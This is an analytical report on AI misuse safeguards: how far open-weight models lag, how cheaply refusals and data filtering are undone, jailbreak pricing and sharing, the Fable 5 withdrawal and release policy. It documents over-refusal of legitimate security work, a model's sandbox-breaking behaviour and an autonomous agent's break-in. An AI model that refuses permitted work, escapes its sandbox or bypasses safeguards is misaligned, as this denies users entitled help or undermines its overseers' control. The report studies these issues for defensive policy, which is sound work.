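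Better refusal training does little to solve the problem. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

### How far open-weight models trail

If open-weight models can't keep their safeguards, the main protection left is that they are less capable. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed models. The lower figure came from a broad index of test scores, and the higher one, an upper bound, came from the length of tasks models could complete. The institute suggested that the figures might differ because trailing developers tune their models more heavily for well-known tests, or because open models struggle more with long tasks.

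Newer estimates of how far open-weight models lag in general ability are mostly near or below four months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months among models released between January and May 2026, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks. The latest estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

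The lag seems longer in computer security. In July, UK AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The two estimates used different tests, so Barry's higher figure doesn't show that the lag has started to grow again.

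Attackers may have to wait longer than these figures suggest. Researchers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up, so average lags leave out abilities that no open-weight model has matched yet. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If none did so until April 2027, the lag for those abilities would be a year.

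Some tests also score closed models with their safeguards on. Mozilla notes that one widely used index scores Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol this way, with weaker models answering some questions. This may make the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than it would be for an attacker who had jailbroken the closed ones.

Safeguards might even lengthen the lag. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and a White House adviser has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weak at developing attacks, since a guarded model would give it few examples to learn from. But Moonshot may instead have put less work into computer security.

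### The adaptation buffer

People who favour strong safeguards on the leading models can accept that other models will catch up and still value the delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period when we know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

Toner argues against trying to keep a dangerous capability out of attackers' hands forever, because reproducing it gets cheaper every year. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer in a couple of years. Toner compares this to nuclear weapons needing less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

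The buffer gives governments and companies time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop broad-spectrum vaccines, stockpile protective equipment and help power grid operators improve their security. Developers can also build the newest AI into defensive software before attackers get anything comparable. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls for more attention to such measures alongside restrictions on what AI systems can do.

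A simple calculation shows how much delay a safeguard can provide. Suppose a new hosted model is the first that can help a novice with some harmful task, and open-weight models can do the same L months later. If the hosted model's safeguards hold for H months, attackers have to wait for whichever comes first:

delay = min(H, L).

| Lag of open-weight models | Safeguards hold for 1 month | Safeguards hold for 6 months | Safeguards hold for 3 years |
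|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 3 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 6 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |

If open-weight models lag by six months, safeguards give six months of protection in this calculation, whether they hold for six months or three years. In practice, the longer-lasting safeguards would give a little more, because some attackers can't run an open-weight model or would find it less reliable.

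Longer-lasting safeguards also help because the lag before open-weight models catch up is uncertain. If the lag is equally likely to be 3 or 12 months, safeguards that hold for 6 months delay attackers by 4.5 months on average, and those that hold for 3 years delay them by 7.5 months. Weak safeguards provide little of this delay, since attackers who can break them within a month have no reason to wait for an open-weight model.

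The delay also depends on the attacker. UK government experts have found universal jailbreaks within hours even on well-guarded models, so a team of similar skill may face almost no delay unless the developer keeps finding and fixing jailbreaks. Novices wait much longer if nobody publishes a working jailbreak. The delay therefore protects mainly against the large number of people who couldn't break the best models themselves.

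Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer: slowing the spread of a capability, for example by keeping the newest models private for a while, and recognising earlier that the capability is coming. If a developer's tests give defenders three months' notice before a model's release, and the capability takes another six months to spread, they have nine months to prepare.

Even a nine-month delay may be too short. If a hospital needs 18 months to replace vulnerable software, a six-month delay still leaves it exposed for 12 months. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI similarly points out that hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can. He was responding to Clem Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, who argues that open models help defenders because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to help defend against a breach.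 Papadatos and Delangue can both be right, since a company with skilled engineers can use a new model almost at once, while a hospital may not have anyone to install it.

Governments haven't used the time well so far. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance expected AI to accelerate cyber threats dramatically within months. It also reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risks were slowing preparations. The buffer could also end suddenly if, as Toner warns, someone finds a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking.

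### Removing dangerous material from training data

Attackers can undo refusals with few resources because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep it out by filtering the training data. Their software searched the documents for terms associated with biological threats and flagged those with two or more, which were less than 10 percent of the total. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed some of them and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

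They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the targeted biology but did about as well as an unfiltered one in other subjects. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore that knowledge, more than ten times as much training as earlier methods withstood. Training on unrelated text, which quickly weakened another safeguard, didn't restore the knowledge either.

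Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information that someone supplied with the question. The other safeguard, which disrupts a finished model's processing of certain subjects, helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the information for the model could often use it directly, so the model may add little. Their tests measured knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make them.

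Ten thousand training steps is also less work than it may seem. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing this safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing. They assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model, which many novices don't.

Developers usually publish the weights of specialised models that learn patterns in proteins. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of such models, which ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected their other work. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, as the filtered ones gained only 36 percent as much skill at predicting the effects of viral mutations. But much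 of the loss came from one family of viruses, and for some other families filtering made almost no difference.

Further training restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one advanced AI chip and cost $47 to $79. Between the two largest models, the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, restoring a model 100 times as large would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, though this is a long way to extrapolate from protein models. That much would discourage a curious student but not a funded group, and once one group has paid, it can share the restored model with everyone.

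Developers can also confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training, then remove that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this would let a developer keep a complete version for trusted users. Both approaches probably suit biology better than computer security. Most customers can do without detailed virology, but a model with little knowledge of software flaws is likely to write worse code.

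### Minimum standards

If attackers look for the weakest model, developers could agree on a minimum level of protection. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which developers would ensure that no known or easily discovered version of a listed set of jailbreaks reliably gets useful help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Several companies already use the necessary defences, so FAR.AI considers the standard achievable without new research. It suggests that governments could require compliance when they buy AI services and use the standard to decide which models most need testing.

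FAR.AI acknowledges that a model could meet the standard and still be insecure. The standard leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which skilled groups are most likely to use. It would help mainly against novices and people who reuse published jailbreaks.

Partial compliance would achieve much less than full compliance. On FAR.AI's figures, if only Grok 4.5 improved to the level of the strongest models, the cost of the cheapest jailbreak among the four models would rise from $58 to $278, the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini improved too, the lowest cost would exceed $14,000. Attackers could still use an open-weight model for any task it can do.

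A different standard would therefore be needed for open-weight developers. It could require them to filter training data, test their models after someone has tried to remove the safeguards, and delay releasing the weights when the results are bad. Z.ai has already voluntarily delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to complete safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company gave access only to selected security partners in the meantime. Each month of delay adds a month to the adaptation buffer if no other open-weight model is as capable.

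Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers could also comply, by adding their own classifiers and closing suspicious accounts. This wouldn't stop people with their own servers, but it could delay others until models that fit on a home computer became capable enough. Epoch AI found in 2025 that such models took a year or less to catch up to a level the best closed models had reached.

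Governments have made little progress towards rules that would cover all these companies. The US government's voluntary framework reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models yet, and Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open weights and decided against it. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. Since Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models, a standard that applied only in the United States would leave attackers many alternatives. In essays published by Brookings, members of an unofficial US–China dialogue have explored whether the two countries could cooperate against AI misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. Both governments have reason to fear such groups, but the Chinese government could see a US limit on open weights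 as an attempt to hold back China's AI companies.

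## What the balance implies for releasing a model

A developer with a finished model must decide who may use it and with which safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the rule that the Forum's members, including the leading American developers, already follow. They set capability thresholds in advance, test whether a new model has reached one, and add safeguards if the model could enable serious harm without them.

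This rule covers when to add safeguards but not how strong they must be before release. The cost ratio doesn't determine that either, because it leaves out how many people want to misuse the model and how much harm it would help them do.

### Who a higher price stops

A safeguard prevents harm when a jailbreak takes more effort or money than a would-be misuser will spend. The harm prevented is the extra damage that person would have done with the model's help, and the total benefit is the sum of that damage across everyone the safeguard stops. The developer has to weigh this benefit against the cost of the safeguards and the value lost when they block harmless requests.

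In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people want to misuse a hosted model, and no other model would be as useful to them. 900 would each spend up to $50, 90 up to $1,000, and 10 up to $50,000.

| Price of a jailbreak | People stopped | People who still get through |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0 | 1,000 |
| $300 | 900 | 100 |
| $14,000 | 990 | 10 |

The two higher prices are close to FAR.AI's figures in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Raising the price tenfold, from $30 to $300, stops 900 people. Raising it almost 47-fold, from $300 to $14,000, stops only 90 more. Tripling it to $42,000 would stop nobody else. The benefit of a higher price depends on how much people are willing to spend, which no test of the model can measure.

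Suppose the developer spends $1 million to reach a price of $300 and another $20 million to reach $14,000. The first million stops 900 people at about $1,100 each, and the next $20 million stops 90 more at about $222,000 each. The cost ratio still improves from about 1:3,300 to 1:1,500, which makes the second investment look better than the first. The extra $20 million is a very good use of money if a few of those 90 people would have released a pathogen, but a poor one if they would have defaced websites.

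The ten best-funded people can account for more of the added damage than all the others combined. Suppose the model's help would add $1,000 of damage for each person in the largest group, $20,000 for each in the middle group and $1 million for each of the ten. A price of $14,000 stops 99 percent of the people but prevents only $2.7 million of the $12.7 million in total damage, or about 21 percent.

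But well-funded groups often have their own experts and tools. If the model added only $50,000 of damage for each of the ten, the total would be $3.2 million, and the same safeguards would prevent about 84 percent of it. Developers therefore need to know how much a model helps skilled attackers, not just novices, before judging whether strong safeguards are enough to justify a release.

### When someone shares a jailbreak

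The example assumes everyone has to pay for their own jailbreak. If one person spends $14,000 finding one and posts it online, the other 990 can copy it for almost nothing. The ten best-funded people have good reason to keep theirs secret, so the person who posts one may well be a hobbyist or researcher who wants credit.

Suppose the 990 make their attempts at evenly spaced times over a year, and each needs only one session. About 27 of them get through if the developer fixes the flaw after 10 days, and about 244 if the fix takes 90 days. Four shared jailbreaks in a year, each working for 10 days, would let about 108 through.

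These figures may be too low, because people waiting for a jailbreak could all use it on the first day. They may also be too high for long projects, since someone who needs weeks of help would lose access partway through.

Fixing jailbreaks quickly depends on people reporting them. AI Frontiers describes Anthropic's reporting programme for computer security jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. Telling them matters because a jailbreak that works on several companies' models stays useful to attackers until all of them have fixed it. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic's programme doesn't pay for reports, though, and AI Frontiers calls for similar programmes covering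 biological weapons and other dangers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's order of June 12, 2026 is the clearest case so far of a jailbreak leading to a model's withdrawal. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive computer security.

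The Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The administration did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The Commerce Department can use this act to tell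 a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Since Fable 5 is the same model underneath, only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. A jailbreak that removed the safeguards could have helped even skilled attackers a great deal.

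Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is much less alarming. It says that Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. It named eight models that it had tested on the exploit, and all of them could produce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

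If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no additional help, and withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost no harm from it. But Anthropic didn't explain how it had tested the other models. This matters because a model can find a flaw much more easily when it is shown the faulty code than when it has to search a whole program. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so attackers might still have been able to use the bypass to find more serious ones.

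Much of this account comes only from Anthropic, including the contents of Amazon's report, the tests of other models and the conclusion that the bypass involved only routine defensive work. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* (The Decoder) and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Infosecurity Magazine) repeat these claims without independent evidence. Anthropic also says CAISI tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed Fable 5's return, but his statement, as Bove reports it, was about the model's "alignment" with US interests and didn't address the technical findings.

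Outsiders criticised both sides. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and said he couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order would push Chinese-born researchers to leave American companies. Just Security objected that private orders to single companies leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

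Some suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company tried to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. This history makes the suspicion understandable but doesn't show why the Commerce Department acted in June.

Others blamed Anthropic's publicity. The company had argued that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly, then promoted Fable 5 by describing the safeguards that kept users from its full abilities. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," the security researcher Peter Girnus wrote. The publicity may help explain the government's reaction, but it doesn't affect how dangerous the Amazon bypass was.

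Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it did so through a transparent process set out in law. It objected to withdrawing a widely used model over one narrow jailbreak, and said that applying this standard to every leading developer would halt nearly all new releases. The UK AI Security Institute's results support that claim, since its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Willison quoted an Axios report that one option was to make sure nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models, though Axios added that this might be impossible.

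On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the export controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model was available again the next day.

Anthropic says Fable 5's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give some information but not enough to help an attacker. The 99 percent figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

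The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. The Decoder notes that users had already complained that the first version of Fable 5 was too restrictive. Anthropic admitted the increase but gave no figure, so outsiders can't judge whether the benefits justify the extra blocking. By Anthropic's own account, the behaviour it targets was hardly dangerous, so the classifier's main benefit may have been helping to get the model back on the market.

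### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has four criteria. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security staff use to rate software flaws.

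| Criterion | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts' work |
| Breadth | It works on only one vulnerability | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
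| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain is another name for uplift, and breadth is the number of harmful tasks it applies to. The other two criteria affect how many people could use the jailbreak and how soon.

In a fuller draft published after Fable 5's return, Anthropic adds the four scores to produce a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times as serious as the one below. If each extra point represents several times as much danger, adding points is like multiplying the dangers. This makes sense because the harm from a jailbreak depends roughly on the uplift per person multiplied by the number of people who use it.

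A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's account is correct, the Amazon bypass would probably get that rating. Reviewers can't set the level below the one given by the total score, but they can raise it if, for example, a repair will take a long time or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so attackers would gain nothing from the model's help.

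By the same reasoning, jailbreaks of a well-guarded model become less serious on this scale if another company releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The scale correctly measures what each jailbreak adds, but every company's jailbreaks could receive lower severity grades even as the danger to the public grows.

The grades also depend on who assigns them. A developer that wants to keep selling its model has an incentive to find that weaker models can do the same things. The rule against lowering a level does little to prevent this, because the developer can choose low scores from the start. Outside testers with access to the jailbreak and the comparison models could check the scores.

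The Frontier Model Forum's later proposal, which Ferreira reported in November 2026, uses criteria that closely resemble three of Anthropic's. A common scale would be most useful if rival companies and government testers applied it to the same jailbreaks and compared their scores. It would still be of limited use in a release decision, because it grades jailbreaks that people have already found, and the developer has to estimate how many remain undiscovered.

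### Choosing how to release

A developer can publish a model's weights, offer the model to everyone behind strict safeguards, release it in stages, limit it to vetted users, or withhold it. The choice affects which attackers can misuse the model and what honest users lose.

| Option | Effect on people who want to misuse the model | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Almost anyone who can run the model can remove its refusals | Few restrictions |
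| Hosted release with a wide safety margin | Stops those who can't afford a strong jailbreak | Many blocked requests in sensitive subjects |
| Staged release | Delays those outside the first group | A delay for everyone else |
| Access for vetted users | Forces attackers to deceive the developer or take over an account | Checks, and no access for those who fail them or never apply |
| Withholding | Stops everyone until a comparable model appears | No use of the model at all |

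Open release makes the most sense when people can already download something equally dangerous, so the new model adds little uplift. A developer that is unsure about uplift can start with a hosted model and publish the weights later, but it can't recall weights once people have downloaded them.

A wide safety margin is easier to adjust. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorted computer security requests into four groups. It set out to block all requests in the most dangerous group, such as those for help with ransomware or sabotaging power stations. It also blocked a second group, which includes writing exploits and breaking into systems for authorised tests, because criminals make the same requests.

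The third group leans towards defence and includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but it blocks a large fraction as a safety margin. The fourth group covers everyday work such as debugging and installing security updates, which the classifiers should let through but sometimes block.

A developer can set classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them may reach only those requests. The developer can start with a wide margin of such requests and narrow it as evidence comes in, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. This works only if the developer can tell whether a margin that nobody has broken is wider than it needs to be, which requires continued testing.

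Vetting helps most with the second group, and Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking such requests until it can better restrict access to people it knows are trustworthy. That may be hard on a large scale, since in June the company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals. Checking a few hundred organisations is much easier than checking millions of people, but it leaves out independent researchers and small companies. A group with $50,000 might also bribe someone at an approved organisation.

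Staged release gives defenders a head start. Anthropic introduced Mythos to a small group before it offered Fable 5 to the public, and the government followed the same order when it lifted the restrictions. The first users can repair their own software and report jailbreaks while few possible attackers have access. However, a few hundred organisations won't try everything that millions of users will, so the developer may learn more from the first stage about how useful the model is than about how well its safeguards will hold.

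Withholding the model is the only one of these options that would stop all ten of the best-funded attackers in the example, assuming nobody steals it. It protects the public only until another developer releases something similar, so its main value is the adaptation buffer. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, which was probably too short for most defenders to prepare, and it also took the models away from people doing defensive work.

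### Government review before release

Disputes like the one in June would be easier to settle before millions of people depend on a model. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their planned safeguards. Government staff could then measure the models' capabilities and try to break the safeguards. The company also promised to report significant jailbreaks promptly, share its fixes for testing, and provide staff and computing power.

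Such tests could show whether the bypass gave attackers anything they couldn't get from weaker models, which was the most important question in June. Government testers may also have classified knowledge of what hostile groups can already do, which would improve their estimates of uplift. But they would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the public would need to know what they had decided.

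In August 2026, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #79* that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of leading models but was not releasing it publicly. If the standard is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government applies it equally to every company. Anthropic has called for strong regulation that applies equally, which would also keep it from being the only company under such restrictions.

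Developers are planning their own standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The companies know their own models well, but they would also have an interest in standards their products already meet.

A standard requiring that nobody can jailbreak a model would probably block every release. A more practical standard would specify the harm, the attacker and the attacker's resources. It might require that a team with $50,000 and a month can't get substantially more help with a biological weapon than it could get from models already available. Testers could at least try to check that, and a model would not fail just because of a narrow bypass like the one Anthropic described.

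### What each view recommends

None of the three views of the balance comes with a single release policy, but each makes some options more attractive.

If attackers are gaining, a developer should expect a model's safeguards to weaken after release as better attacking tools appear. This favours staged release and vetted access for the most capable models, and withholding abilities that would greatly help even skilled attackers. It is also a strong argument against publishing such a model's weights, since the developer could not respond when attacks became easier. Some people who distrust safeguards would instead release models openly, because they think attackers will get the help anyway and want defenders to have it too.

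Those who think defenders can gain by investing have more reason to favour a broad hosted release. If jailbreaks are expensive and quickly fixed, most would-be misusers can't get through, and withholding the model would deprive many honest users to stop a few well-funded groups. A wide safety margin at launch fits this view because the developer can narrow it as the classifiers improve. The argument is weakest when a few groups could do most of the damage, as in the version of the example where the ten best-funded attackers account for $10 million of the $12.7 million in damage.

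People who doubt there is a single balance would choose safeguards separately for each subject and type of user. The same model could have a wide margin for biology, where few customers need the blocked answers, and vetted access for exploit writing, which many legitimate users need. This is the most convincing of the three approaches, because uplift, budgets and the harm from false positives all differ between subjects. But it takes the most work and is possible only while the developer controls access to the model.

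## Whether defences based on refusal remain viable

Most safeguards on a hosted model withhold an answer, either because the model declines the request or because a classifier blocks it. People debating whether refusal still works often conflate three claims: that developers can make it unbreakable, that they can make it hard to break, and that it is enough by itself.

Hardly anyone who builds safeguards believes refusal can be unbreakable. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it wrote that full robustness to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" for any model. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

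The evidence that refusal can be hard to break is much better, at least for models with strong classifiers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an outside partner tested Fable 5 with harmful one-message requests about cyberattacks and 30 public jailbreak techniques, and that the model complied with none of the requests. This is good evidence of protection against novices, who depend on published jailbreaks. But Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 116 kinds of jailbreak, tested defences on two small open-weight models, and found that strong refusal training did not necessarily make a model resistant to jailbreaks.

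Refusal is not enough by itself, even where it is hard to break, because an attacker can switch to another model or ask for help that looks innocent. According to Axios, the hackers in logs that Talos recovered used mostly closed models, whose developers could have refused them. Refusal can also come too late when a model acts as an agent. Mia and colleagues found that a filter could block a harmful final answer after the agent had already planned or used its tools unsafely.

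### Reading purpose from a request

To refuse the right people, a system has to infer how they intend to use the answer, usually from the text alone. The forts in Jervis's example were easy to recognise as defensive because they couldn't cross a border, but a list of flaws in a web server is as useful for breaking into it as for repairing it.

Few people have a legitimate need for help turning a pathogen into a weapon, so a developer can refuse such requests without knowing who sent them. Those who do, such as biodefence researchers, can apply for vetted access. But attackers and defenders both ask models to find software flaws, often in the same words, and defenders probably do so far more often.

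Harmful and legitimate requests are harder to separate in biology as a whole, so refusing everything that resembles weapons work would also obstruct medicine. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

Models often misjudge the purpose of a request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests for identical actions with different introductions. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) compared answers to the same tasks with different apparent intents and found that small rewordings could reverse a model's behaviour. A model could look safe on average while treating matched requests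 inconsistently.

Linder and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably deduce a user's intent from a request. They would have developers ignore the stated purpose and rate the technical content on five points:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer demonstrates
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for it

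A very strict policy might allow only requests with low potential harm and at least moderate defensive benefit. This would make decisions more consistent, though the experts who rated requests sometimes disagreed. It still couldn't distinguish an attacker from a defender who makes the same request.

Anthropic used a rule of this kind for Claude Opus 5. The model may look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic says searching binaries is "more commonly used offensively". A company normally has the source code of its own products, while an outsider may have only the binary. The rule is imperfect, because attackers can also read open-source code and defenders often have to examine malicious software in binary form. But applying it doesn't require guessing a user's motives.

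### Missed attacks or false positives

A classifier typically scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. In the invented example below, attackers send 100 requests about biological weapons and 100 about software flaws. Innocent users send 50 similar requests about weapons and 9,900 about flaws.

| Subject and threshold | Attackers' requests blocked | Attackers' requests allowed | Innocent requests blocked | Innocent requests allowed |
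|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, lenient | 90 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Biological weapons, strict | 99 | 1 | 45 | 5 |
| Software flaws, lenient | 30 | 70 | 990 | 8,910 |
| Software flaws, strict | 90 | 10 | 5,940 | 3,960 |

For biological weapons, the strict threshold blocks nine more of the attackers' requests than the lenient one, but also 20 more innocent requests, or about two for each extra attacker request blocked. For software flaws, it blocks 60 more of the attackers' requests and 4,950 more innocent ones, or about 83 for each. The lenient threshold avoids most of those mistaken refusals but lets through 70 of the attackers' 100 requests about software flaws.

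The stricter threshold for software flaws is worthwhile only if the harm from answering an attacker is more than about 83 times the benefit of answering an innocent user. That could be true of a flaw in a widely used operating system, but probably not of one in a small company's website.

A better classifier would help where attackers' requests differ from defenders'. If both groups sent exactly the same words, however, a classifier that saw only those words would have to block the same share of each, so stopping 90 percent of attackers would also stop 90 percent of defenders.

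Anthropic reports that in tests of computer security requests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. The company gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and says Fable 5.1's classifiers are therefore more likely to block a request than those on Opus 5.

Refusal-based defences can block legitimate requests or allow harmful ones, but the rates of these errors can change. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60 percent in computer security and 40 percent in biology, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

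If the computer security figure is comparable with Fable 5.1's earlier cut, the total reduction from Fable 5's level was about 84 percent in five months. Part of that reduction came from looser rules rather than better classifiers.

### What refusals cost honest users

In an August 2026 article, Cisco Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the burden on security teams when safeguards meant for the general public obstruct legitimate work, such as determining what malicious software does. After a refusal, an analyst has to do the work by hand, and during a live attack the lost time helps the intruder.

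The article's main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous AI agent carried out the attack and that staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the work because it included real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

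Talos says that having to switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't say how long the delay was. Hugging Face advises defenders to have their own capable model ready before an incident, but says this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Talos draws a different lesson, which is that security teams should control the safeguards on the models they use, either by running models themselves or by sending refused requests to a less restricted one. It also recommends that they measure how often their models refuse.

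Refusals probably hinder attackers less than defenders, because attackers can switch models without consulting a legal department or worrying about where their data goes. But refusals did slow some attackers in Talos's own logs, so its claim that they don't hinder attackers at all goes too far.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals. The rate was 43.8 percent for requests to strengthen systems against attack and 34.3 percent for requests to analyse malicious software. No model refused to analyse logs.

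Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2 percent and Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 percent. The differences suggest that much of the burden depended on the developers' choices. All three models date from 2024, so these rates don't describe current ones.

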